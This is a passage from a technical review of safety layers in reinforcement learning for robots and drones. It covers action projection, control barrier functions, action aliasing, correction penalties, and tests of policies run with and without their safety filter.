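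The layer also changes which states and actions the training data cover. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues expect this to speed up learning, because the policy spends no time on crashes and other states it should never reach. The policy also learns little about how to recover from those states. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a layer that makes the smallest sufficient correction moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe actions. Suppose the proposals for one action component follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the layer requires at least 0.5. The layer then raises about 69% of the proposals to exactly 0.5, so the data contain many examples of that value and few of the safe actions above it. A layer that replaces unsafe proposals with random safe actions spreads the data more evenly.

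### Three places for the layer

Engineers can add the layer after training, run it during training as part of the environment, or build it into the policy and differentiate through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the last two, calling them "safe environment" and "safe policy" training. In all three cases the algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward, but the recorded action differs from case to case.

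| Place of the layer | Action in the training data | What the policy learns to control |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training | the proposed action, which the machine also executed | the machine without a layer |
| Part of the environment | usually the proposed action, sometimes the executed one | the machine and layer together |
| Part of the policy | the executed action | the machine, with the layer as the policy's last step |

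Adding the safety layer after training is simplest, and engineers can change the layer without retraining the policy. However, the policy then controls a different system from the one it was trained on.

If the layer is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a correction. Suppose the policy proposes $(-1, 2)$ and the layer executes $(0.5, 2)$. The simplest method stores the proposal and the reward that followed. The second stores the proposal but subtracts a penalty from the reward. The third stores the executed action instead of the proposal, and the fourth stores both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

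On-policy algorithms such as PPO need the proposed action, because the current policy did not choose the executed action, $(0.5, 2)$. Off-policy algorithms can use the executed action, which caused the outcome. But if they use only that action, the data contain no information about what happens after an unsafe proposal. In experiments on a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing interventions improved performance.

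Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safety layer is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a sufficiently permissive layer does not lower the performance training eventually reaches. In practice, training often stops short of the optimum, and how far short depends on what the policy can learn from a corrected action.

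### Different proposals, same action

Take a layer that requires the first action component to be at least 0.5. In the closed-form correction from the first section, $a = (1,0)$ and $b = 0.5$. The proposal $(-1, 2)$ is 1.5 short of the constraint and $(-3, 2)$ is 3.5 short, so the layer computes

$$(-1,2) + 1.5\,(1,0) = (0.5,\,2), \qquad (-3,2) + 3.5\,(1,0) = (0.5,\,2).$$

When the safety layer replaces two unsafe proposals with the same safe action, the next state and the reward are also the same. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It affects all unsafe proposals on a line running straight out from a point on the safety boundary, and it can prevent the policy from learning that one proposal was closer to a safe action than another.

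The damage is easiest to calculate for a deterministic policy, which gives a single action for each state. Many algorithms train such a policy together with a second network, the *critic*. The critic estimates $q(x,u)$, the expected return if the machine takes action $u$ in state $x$ and follows the policy afterwards. Training then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction that increases the critic's estimate:

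$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u)\big].$$

If the layer is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. A perfect critic gives the same value to $(-1,2)$, $(-3,2)$ and every proposal between them. Its slope in that direction is zero, so the policy receives no signal to raise the first component. A real critic is a network fitted to samples, so it may slope a little where the true function is flat. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this error can help.

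If the layer is part of the policy, the critic learns only from executed actions and has no such flat region. The information disappears in the derivative of the layer instead. Let $F(u)$ be the executed action and $n = a/\|a\|$ the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. For a proposal that breaks the constraint,

$$F(u) = u + \frac{b - a^{\top}u}{\|a\|^2}\,a = u - n\,n^{\top}u + \frac{b}{\|a\|}\,n .$$

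The last term does not depend on $u$, so the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = I - n\,n^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } n = (1,0).$$

For a proposal well inside the safe actions the layer changes nothing, and the Jacobian is the identity $I$.

To see the effect, suppose the value of an executed action is $q(u) = -(u_1-1)^2-(u_2-1)^2$. The best action is then $(1,1)$, which the layer allows. At $(0.5, 2)$ the gradient of $q$ is $(1,-2)$, meaning that the first component should rise and the second should fall. On the way back to the policy, the gradient passes through the Jacobian:

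$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The policy learns to lower the second component to 1, but the first stays at $-1$. Training ends with the layer executing $(0.5, 1)$, which is worth $-0.25$, although an action worth 0 was available. In general, the Jacobian removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary and leaves the part along it. At a corner, where two constraints apply, it removes the whole gradient for a two-component action. For example, if the second component also had to be at most 1.5, the layer would move $(-1, 2)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$ and the Jacobian would be zero. Changing the critic's accuracy doesn't help, because the Jacobian removes these parts of the gradient whatever the critic estimates.

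PPO and similar algorithms use stochastic policies, which draw each action from a probability distribution. The algorithms make a proposal more likely if it turned out better than expected, without differentiating the layer. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for one class of these algorithms, whose critics estimate only the values of states, placing the layer in the environment or in the policy gives identical weight updates. The proof covers A2C but not PPO. Aliasing still occurs in this case, since $(-1,2)$ and $(-3,2)$ receive the same credit.

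### Penalizing the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r'_k = r_k - w\,\|u^{\text{prop}}_k - u^{\text{exec}}_k\|^2 .$$

With $w = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.225 for the proposal $(-1,2)$ and 1.225 for $(-3,2)$, which distinguishes them. The penalty adds a slope of $2w(0.5-u_1)$ in the missing direction, which is 0.3 for the first proposal and 0.7 for the second. A fixed penalty for every intervention would be the same for both proposals and leave them aliased.

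When the layer is part of the environment, the critic also learns to predict future penalties. The policy can then learn to avoid both actions that the layer corrects immediately and states in which the layer will soon have to intervene.

When the layer is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward is not enough, because its effect still passes through the Jacobian. Researchers instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This term moves unsafe proposals towards the boundary, but its gradient shrinks to zero there. In the example above, the policy would again end up executing $(0.5, 1)$. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that learns from the proposed actions and predicts future corrections. Its gradient bypasses the layer, and in their illustration the policy moved past the boundary into the interior.

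They tested these variants on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With deterministic policies and no remedy, placing the layer in the environment clearly worked better than placing it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several training runs with the layer in the policy never converged. With the remedies, at least one version with the layer in the policy matched or beat the penalized environment version on each task, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

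The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and on energy management. The simpler loss term did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles and the best safe action is often on the boundary. The comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each remedy, so it assumes the designer has already found a good one. On the pendulum, a large weight significantly reduced performance when the layer was part of the environment. A penalty also changes the objective, and a policy that avoids corrections may stay farther from obstacles than the task requires.

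### A quadrotor trained with its safety filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provide the most complete experiment on these choices. They trained PPO policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with a predictive safety filter that planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps per second. They tested three changes to ordinary training:

- **Filtering actions:** the drone executes the filter's action, and PPO learns from the proposed one.
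- **Penalizing corrections:** the reward loses $w$ times the squared correction.
- **Safe resets:** each episode starts from a state for which the filter can find a safe plan.

The drone had to follow a point along a figure eight for five seconds. Each step earned $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the drone's distance from the point, so a perfect flight would score 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so following the path perfectly would break the constraints and the filter would have to intervene.

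They first trained policies with every combination of the three changes, setting $w=1$ whenever they penalized corrections. Filtering actions brought violations during training close to zero. Safe resets sped up learning and raised the final return, and penalizing corrections made the input smoother. Using all three together gave the highest return and the fewest training violations.

They then varied the penalty. The standard policies trained without the filter or safe resets and lost a fixed amount $\beta$ for each violation. The other policies trained with all three changes, using different weights $w$. The table gives the means, including the return in the final test with and without the filter. The rate of change of the input, a measure of chattering, comes from the test with the filter.

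| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input rate of change | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\beta=0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Standard | $\beta=0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard | $\beta=0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Standard | $\beta=1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes | $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
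| All three changes | $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The large drop in training violations is the clearest result. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution, so the layer was not strictly hard. The final simulation tests had no violations with the filter on.

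The evidence that training with the filter raises the return is weaker. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 and the best standard policy scored 210.3, but each figure varied by about 14 between training runs and starting states. Training with the filter reduced chattering, but so did a penalty for violations. The standard policy with $\beta=1$ had almost as smooth an input as the smoothest policy trained with the filter.

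The standard policies scored higher without the filter than with it, since nothing prevented them from flying the whole figure eight. When the filter was removed, the policies trained with it and a small correction penalty collapsed to returns of 11.2 and 31.2. Action aliasing is a plausible cause, because a small penalty does little to correct a proposed action that the filter always repairs. At $w=10$, the mean return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied far more without it. With the filter on, the policies with $w=1$ and $w=10$ looked almost equally good. Larger penalties reduced violations in the unfiltered test, but policies from every kind of training still committed some.

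Training with all three changes took about five times as long per step as standard training. Policies trained with action filtering and safe resets passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as standard training, so at that speed they would still need about twice the computing time. For the real flights, the researchers used a more detailed simulator, in which the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

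Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies for the real drone with domain randomization and added noise, then flew a longer figure eight with a maximum score of 375. The filter was on in every flight. A policy trained with the filter returned 316.1, 20% more than the 263.5 from standard training without a penalty. But standard training with $\beta=1$ scored 311.7 and had the smoothest input of all. They suggest that the filter made so little difference to this comparison because the task in the real flights was simpler.

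The real drone also deviated more from the filter's model. The largest prediction error in the identification data was 0.1267, but because the data contained many outliers, the researchers set the filter's error bound to 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. The formal guarantee therefore did not cover some errors they had already observed.

### Oscillation and standstill

Chattering can occur even when neither the policy nor the layer is faulty. The policy steers towards a boundary, the layer steers away from it, and at the next step the drone is far enough away for the layer to let the policy's action through again. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* reports this behavior on a real Crazyflie with a conventional linear controller. The controller tracked a path that extended beyond the permitted space, and an ordinary predictive filter made the drone oscillate by 16.3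 cm on average near the boundary. The version that minimizes corrections over ten steps reduced this to 3.6 cm, but it again intervened more often, on an average of 194 of 497 steps instead of 76.

The oscillation can also weaken the safety guarantee. Engineers usually fit the layer's model to smoother inputs, and a rapidly alternating input may cause prediction errors larger than the layer allows for. Changing the layer, as in this experiment, can reduce chattering without retraining the policy, but in simulation the ten-step version took about 60% longer to compute each action.

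A CBF layer can also cause the deadlock described in the first section. For the robot in the room, whose action is its velocity, the correction at the edge of an obstacle has a familiar form. There $h=0$, so $b=0$, and a proposal that points into the obstacle becomes

$$u^{\text{exec}} = (I - n\,n^{\top})\,u^{\text{prop}} .$$

This matrix removed part of the gradient during training, and here it removes the same part of the motion. If the policy's action would drive the robot straight at the obstacle, no motion is left. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a point where this happens an *undesired equilibrium*. They prove that under a CBF layer these points occur only on the boundary of the safe set, where the correction exactly cancels the motion that the policy would have caused. Changing $\alpha$, which sets how fast the robot may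 approach the boundary, does not remove them.

Whether the point traps other robots depends on the policy. Put the goal at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1 at $(2, 0)$. The policy proposes the velocity $(-k_1x,\,-k_2y)$, which leads to the goal from anywhere in an empty room. A robot at $(3,0)$, directly behind the obstacle, stops. If it sits at an angle $\varphi$ around the edge from there, the layer leaves it sliding along the edge, away from $(3,0)$, at the speed

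$$v = \sin\varphi\,\big[\,2k_1 + (k_1-k_2)\cos\varphi\,\big] \approx (3k_1-k_2)\,\varphi \quad\text{for small } \varphi .$$

If $k_2$ is less than $3k_1$, a small sideways push is enough for the robot to slide around the obstacle and reach the goal. If $k_2$ is larger, the policy pulls the robot back towards the centre line faster than it can slide away, and $(3,0)$ becomes a trap. With $k_2 = 4k_1$, every robot on the edge within about 48 degrees of that point gets stuck there and never reaches the goal, even though the policy works without the obstacle and the layer prevents every collision.

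Mestres and colleagues show that filtered systems can also diverge or enter *limit cycles*, closed paths that they repeat forever. For systems with two state variables, they give layer settings that rule out limit cycles. The chattering measure does not detect a trapped robot because the robot's input is constant. Its intervention rate is high, however, because the layer overrides the policy on every step until the episode times out.

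Training the policy and layer together can remove traps. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) optimized a linear policy like the one above together with the settings of its CBF layer. They penalized distance from the goal along simulated paths, so getting stuck led to a large penalty. In a room with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three traps. After training, all the sampled paths reached the goal without a collision.

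With a single round obstacle, there is always at least one point where a robot under this kind of controller can get stuck. At best, that point is unstable, and any small disturbance frees the robot. Even then, a robot that starts almost exactly behind the obstacle may move away from that point so slowly that the episode times out.

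## Testing the policy with the safety layer switched off

A layer-off test runs one trained policy with its safety layer and again without it, and compares the results. The experimenter freezes the policy's weights, draws a set of starting states and runs every start both ways. In the score $M(\pi,F,e)$ only $F$ changes. With $\varnothing$ for an absent layer, the loss from switching it off is

$$D(\pi)=M(\pi,F,e)-M(\pi,\varnothing,e).$$

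A policy trained with a safety layer depends on it if $D$ is large for either task success or safety. Hamilton and colleagues look for a significant drop in return and success when the layer is switched off, and expect an independent policy to score about the same with the layer on or off.

The runs being compared need the same starting states, because easier ones can make a method look better than it is. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that some had changed the starting states or tuned the settings only for the safe agents. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

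Matched starts also give more information than two averages. Suppose that, of 100 starts, a policy succeeds from 80 with or without the layer, from 15 only with it, from 4 only without it, and from 1 in neither case. Its success rate is 95% with the layer and 84% without, so $D$ is 11 percentage points. This difference does not show that the layer prevented success from 4 starts, perhaps by causing deadlock.

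Some policies receive information about the layer, which complicates the test. For example, the policy in *Learning When to Act* receives a flag showing whether the layer intervened on the previous step. With the layer off, the flag stays at zero even after the policy proposes a dangerous action. One remedy is to keep the layer calculating corrections without applying them. The flag then indicates whether the layer would have intervened, and the log records how often.

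### Why removing the layer is a distribution shift

A robot trained with a safety layer may still propose moving at 1 m/s towards an obstacle half a metre away, because doing so never led to a collision during training. Without the layer, it hits the obstacle after half a second.

Removing the layer changes the dynamics the policy faces, because the same proposal in the same state now leads to a different next state. Momentum adds a further problem. If the layer enforced a speed limit throughout training, the first few unsafe proposals after its removal take the machine to speeds absent from the training data, where the policy has to extrapolate.

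*Learning When to Act* reports an intervention rate of 0% with the SAC algorithm on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a simplified quadrotor. A run without interventions would go the same way from the same start with the layer switched off. The policy could still depend on the layer under other conditions, because a heavier machine or a gust of wind can take it to states where the layer would have to intervene.

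### 880 agents with and without their layer

In an early systematic study, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds per configuration. They tested each agent 100 times with the safety layer on and 100 times with it off. The configurations were split evenly between PPO and SAC, and the tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

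In the docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target. It has to come within 20 m of the target at a speed below 0.2 m/s, and crashes if it arrives faster. The safety layer enforces a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$ in metres:

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d \quad\text{(m/s)}.$$

The speed limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. A spacecraft that obeys it can therefore still arrive slightly too fast, so the safety layer does not guarantee a successful docking.

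Two of the four safety layers tested switch to a backup controller, and the other two make the smallest correction that satisfies a condition of the control barrier function (CBF) type. In each pair, one layer uses a safe set computed in advance and the other simulates a backup manoeuvre. The table gives the PPO agents' success rates in 2D docking, first with the layer on and then with it off.

| Layer used in the test | Trained with layer, no penalty | Trained with layer, penalty on interventions | Trained without layer, no penalty | Trained without layer, penalty on violations |
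|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, precomputed set | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Switch, simulated backup | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| CBF, precomputed set | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| CBF, simulated backup | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.78 → 0.76 |

Hamilton and colleagues' main example of dependence on the safety layer is the switch with a simulated backup. Agents trained with this switch and no penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the layer on and 34% with it off.

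The agents trained with CBF layers are the clearest example of policies that depend on the safety layer. Flying straight in at the speed limit would take about 250 steps from 100 m and 360 steps from 150 m. With the layer on, these agents took 327 and 329 steps on average, and the layer intervened on 88% of steps. In effect, the policy kept commanding more speed and the layer held the spacecraft at the limit. With the layer off, the spacecraft exceeded the limit on more than 90% of steps, and episodes lasted 137 and 124 steps on average.

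### Dependence or plain speeding

A fall in the score when the layer is switched off does not prove that training with the layer caused it. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can only arise in agents that trained with a layer. But in the row with their main example, agents that had never trained with a layer or a penalty fell from 0.73 to 0.27, nearly as far as those that had trained with the layer. Neither group was penalized for speeding during training, so neither had much incentive to obey the limit.

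Subtracting the loss of a policy $\pi_0$ that never trained with a layer, $D(\pi)-D(\pi_0)$, makes it easier to isolate the effect of training with one. The difference is only 0.11 for the switch with a simulated backup, but 0.49 and 0.48 for the two CBF layers, which is much stronger evidence that the layer changed what the policy learned. A plausible reason for the gap is that switching to the backup controller disrupts the approach, while a CBF layer lets the policy command full speed all the way and still dock.

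A policy can also depend on the safety layer without its success rate showing it. With the precomputed switch and no penalty, the success rate hardly changed when the layer was off (0.85 and 0.83), but the spacecraft broke the speed limit on 67% of its steps. The return was even higher without the layer (−18.3 compared with −22.5) because the episodes were shorter and accumulated fewer penalties. A layer-off test therefore needs to count violations as well as successes.

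Comparing the on and off scores within a cell is safer than comparing rows, because both scores come from the same trained agents. The agents in the last column trained without any layer, so as far as the description goes, their training was the same in all four rows. Their success without the layer ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, even though each figure averages ten seeds.

### What a penalty changes

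Agents trained without a safety layer but penalized for violations performed well with the layer on or off. In the best of four configurations, they docked in 91% of episodes with the layer and 93% without it. With the layer off, agents in all four configurations averaged only about one violation per episode of 700 steps or more. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that this training method was the most consistently effective. If training itself has to stay safe, they recommend using a layer and penalizing its interventions.

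Penalizing interventions had mixed results. With the precomputed switch, the agents became independent of the layer, with 1.2 violations in 703 steps when it was switched off. With the simulated backup, switching the layer off still reduced success from 0.73 to 0.46 in 2D docking. In 3D docking, with the same kind of layer and penalty, success was 0.89 with the layer and 0.92 without it.

The size of the penalty probably matters. Each intervention reduces the reward by 0.001, so an agent that triggers the layer 137 times in an episode loses less than 0.14, while a successful docking adds 1. A step above the speed limit reduces the reward by at least 0.1, a hundred times the intervention penalty. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' later quadrotor experiment, increasing the weight on corrections from 1 to 10 raised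 the mean return without the filter to the level reached with it.

The returns may help explain why the same penalty did better in 3D. Agents trained there without a penalty had a mean return of −33.3 even with the layer on, and only the deduction for speeding is large enough to explain such a low figure. The layer evidently let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit at times, so the agents trained with a penalty may also have incurred this larger deduction. In 2D, the corresponding return was 2.0, which suggests that the layer kept the speed within the limit and that the agents there lost little more than the 0.001 deduction.

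### When the test has little to detect

On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with the layer scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether it was on or off during testing. The layer keeps the pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the reward already favors keeping it upright, so by the end of training the layer never had to intervene. A policy is more likely to depend on the layer when the task rewards something the layer blocks, such as speed.

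The exception on the pendulum was PPO trained on the executed actions instead of its own proposals. As expected from the algorithm's design, it performed poorly without the layer. Its mean return fell from 851 to 307, and the average episode ended after 65 of 200 steps because the pendulum had tipped too far.

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the safety layer was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because the SAC agents rarely docked even with the layer on. In 2D their success rate never exceeded 6% in any configuration, so it could hardly fall. Their returns did fall sharply when the layer was removed. With the simulated-backup switch and no penalty, the mean return dropped from 0.5 to −49.2.

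They also conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a layer, and suggest that SAC did poorly partly because their reward values were chosen for PPO. *Learning When to Act* reports the opposite result. On its pendulum task, PPO either updated the control as often as possible or kept triggering the layer, while off-policy algorithms learned the task. Its explanation is that the large penalties for interventions and failures are rare, and off-policy algorithms can learn from the same rare event many times. The two studies used different rewards and penalties, so neither establishes which algorithm is better suited to training with a layer.

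### A filter that runs only in training

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce a policy that no longer needs its layer. In the navigation task, they trained four versions of the policy: with a CBF filter, with a safety reward, with both and with neither. The safety reward is

$$r^{\text{safe}} = 100\left[\min\!\big(a^{\top}u^{\text{prop}}-b,\,0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u^{\text{prop}}-u^{\text{safe}}\|^2}{0.5^2}\right) - 1\right],$$

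where $u^{\text{safe}}$ is the action that the filter would execute. The first term measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition. The exponential term penalizes the size of the correction but can never cost more than 100.

In the earlier example, where the filter cuts the forward speed from 1 to 0.5 m/s, the proposal misses the barrier condition by 0.5 and the correction also has a size of 0.5, so

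$$r^{\text{safe}} = 100\,\big[-0.5 + e^{-1} - 1\big] \approx -113 .$$

The robot can earn at most 20 per step for progress towards the goal, so a single proposal like this outweighs several steps of good progress.

They then tested the policies in 1,000 random environments, with and without the 20% velocity noise. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Training | Filter in the test | Success without noise | Success with noise |
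|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Safety reward only | off | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | on | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | off | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Filter and safety reward | on | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and safety reward | off | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The policy trained only with the filter looks excellent with the filter on. With the filter off, it does worse than the policy trained with neither filter nor safety reward, by 12.7 points without noise and 18.2 points with noise. The policy trained with neither had at least hit obstacles in training and lost reward for it. With 1,000 test environments, gaps this large are very unlikely to come from the choice of layouts. However, Yang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different gap.

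Most of the improvement in the unfiltered policy came from the safety reward. On its own, the reward raised success from 51.4% to 91.9%. Adding the filter during training raised it only to 92.7%, a difference that the random choice of 1,000 layouts could easily produce. With noise, the filter's advantage was 4.1 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. The safety reward depends on the filter's calculation of $u^{\text{safe}}$, even when the robot executes the policy's own proposal. The policy seems to benefit most from the information in the correction, and blocking the unsafe action adds little to the final unfiltered score. Blocking prevented violations during training and made training converge faster.

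The failure rate of the policy trained with both rose from 1.0% with the filter to 7.3% without it, which is a small loss of success but about seven times as many failures. Yang and colleagues describe this policy as having internalized safety, but it did so only in part. The success rates alone don't show how many of these failures were collisions and how many were timeouts.

The experiment did not include a policy that trained with neither and then ran with the filter. Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the 98.8% came from training with the filter and how much the filter would have achieved with any policy.

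Yang and colleagues also ran CBF-RL policies without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. On the 0.3 m steps, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward climbed successfully, while a policy trained with neither caught its feet on the risers. They did not run the filter on the robot for comparison or report success rates, so these trials show that a policy can work without its safety layer, but $D$ cannot be estimated from them.

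### The dispute over dependence

A policy's dependence on the safety layer is harmless if the layer always runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* keeps the filter in place during both training and deployment, so its performance result applies to the filtered controller. On this view, a score measured without the layer describes a system nobody intends to operate. *Learning When to Act* likewise relies on the layer for safety and uses the policy to maximize performance within the layer's limits.

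The docking results partly support this position. With a CBF layer running, agents that trained with it and without a penalty docked in 96% of episodes. Agents that trained without a layer and were penalized for violations docked in 68% or 78% under the same layers, and took more than twice as long. A policy that has learned to push against the speed limit can do its task very well as long as something enforces the limit.

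Yang and colleagues object that the layer often can't run. Besides the noisy state estimates mentioned earlier, they cite the limited time and computing power humanoid robots have for each control step. The computing objection is weak for a layer with a single linear constraint, whose correction takes one line of arithmetic, but stronger for a filter that plans many steps ahead. The sensing objection is harder to answer. On stairs, their training filter uses the distance from the robot's foot to the next riser. The simulator provides this distance, but the real robot climbs without perceiving the terrain, so the same filter would lack an input it needs.

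Even a layer that usually works becomes a greater risk when the policy needs it constantly. Suppose the layer independently misses one in every 1,000 corrections that it should make. For a policy that needs 288 corrections per episode, like the docking agents trained with the precomputed CBF layer and no penalty, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.999^{288} \approx 25\% .$$

For a policy that needs one correction, the chance of missing it is 0.1%. The independence assumption is crude, since real faults such as a failed sensor tend to last for many steps. A single missed correction may also do no damage. But a fault has many more chances to do damage when the policy depends on the safety layer.

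How much unreliability is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. Let $q$ be the share of episodes in which the layer is out of action. If only successes count, the dependent docking agents with the precomputed CBF layer beat the agents trained on violation penalties as long as

$$0.957\,(1-q) + 0.232\,q \;>\; 0.683\,(1-q) + 0.692\,q ,$$

which holds for $q$ up to about 37%. Now suppose that a crash costs as much as 100 successful dockings are worth. If every failure of the dependent agents without the layer is a crash and all other failures are harmless, the break-even point drops to about one episode in 280. An operator who trusts the layer can therefore reasonably accept a dependent policy for a cheap warehouse robot and reject it for a spacecraft.

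The layer-off test covers only a layer that stops working and lets every action through. A faulty layer can also interfere with the policy. In Hamilton and colleagues' 3D docking experiments, a CBF layer with a simulated backup overrode almost every action. Three differently trained groups of agents got exactly the same mean return and episode length with it, because the layer controlled the spacecraft regardless of the policy. Agents trained with violation penalties and no layer docked in 3% of episodes with this layer and 80% without it. Agents trained with this layer failed in every episode once it was off, so switching off the faulty layer would not have helped them.

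A policy can be trained to rely less on the safety layer and still succeed almost as often with the layer on. In the navigation task, training with both the filter and the safety reward gave 99.0% success with the filter on, compared with 98.8% for training with the filter alone. In 2D docking with the CBF layers, the penalty on interventions lowered success with the layer by one or two percentage points and made the approach about 55% longer. Success without the layer rose from about 20% to nearly 80%, although the spacecraft still broke the speed limit on around 40% of its steps.

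## Testing in unseen layouts

A layout test keeps the policy $\pi$ and the safety layer $F$ fixed and changes the surroundings $e$ in the score $M(\pi,F,e)$, so the robot has to cross rooms that were not in its training. This differs from a layer-off test, which changes $F$ and keeps $e$ fixed. A simulator can produce a layout shift just by rearranging obstacles, but the size of the shift is hard to measure.

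### Building a graded test

The experimenter first runs the filtered controller on the training maps to get the baseline $M(0)$. The experimenter then freezes the policy at a saved *checkpoint*, a copy of its weights from one moment in training, and runs it on maps that differ more and more from the training maps. The experimenter has to choose the checkpoint before testing on the new maps, because trying ten checkpoints on a test map and reporting the best one is in effect training on that map.

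The safety layer also has to stay the same between maps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested the effect of changing it, using unfamiliar opponents rather than unfamiliar maps. Two four-legged robots compete to reach a line on a small field, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses. Some policies trained without a safety filter and got one only for the test. When both robots had the same task, the filter raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. When one robot attacked and the other defended, the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. A policy that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of these games. An experimenter who adds or retunes a layer between maps therefore can't tell how much of a change in the score comes from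 the map.

The simplest way to grade maps by difficulty is to count the obstacles. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) tests drones among 100, 200 and 300 obstacles, and the success rate of a plain PPO policy falls from 84% to 70% to 61%. But a count doesn't capture where the obstacles are, and a hundred scattered across the map are easier to pass than a hundred around the goal. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) generates random rooms at three levels of occupancy, so each level covers many layouts. Cinun and Hu drew their maps by hand, which let them narrow a passage on purpose, but each level is a single map, and whoever draws it decides how hard "High Shift" is.

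Layouts labeled harder are not necessarily harder for every controller. In Chen and colleagues' rooms, a competing navigation system called REASAN succeeded in 77.7% of trials at the Hard level and 71.3% at the Medium level.

### Safe now, too late to brake

New layouts make robots approach obstacles at combinations of speed and distance that did not occur in training. A safety layer that checks only the current state can then let a robot get too close to the obstacle.

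The CBF layer for the robot in the room assumes that velocity can change instantly. Suppose it runs on a robot with momentum that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1.5 m/s². With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the layer limits the approach speed to twice the gap, so it first intervenes when the gap is 1 m. But the robot needs $2^2/(2\cdot 1.5) \approx 1.33$ m to stop, so even at full braking it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. Every action passed the layer's check until the robot was already a third of a metre too close to stop. The function in this layer is therefore not a valid CBF for the heavier robot.

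A backup test checks whether the robot could still stop after the proposed action. Suppose the layer decides ten times per second. When the obstacle is 1.6 m away, another step at full speed would leave 1.4 m, enough to brake, so the layer approves it. At 1.5 m, another step would leave 1.3 m, which is too short, so the layer rejects the action and brakes. The robot stops 0.17 m from the obstacle.

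SAFTER, which Cinun and Hu describe in a preprint of October 2026, trains an SAC policy with a layer of this kind. The layer treats the robot's current velocity command as part of the state, so that the command has a kind of momentum. It turns each of 120 readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into a fixed obstacle point and then simulates a backup manoeuvre in which the command decays to zero. With $x^{\text{b}}(\tau)$ for the predicted state after $\tau$ seconds of this manoeuvre, the layer requires

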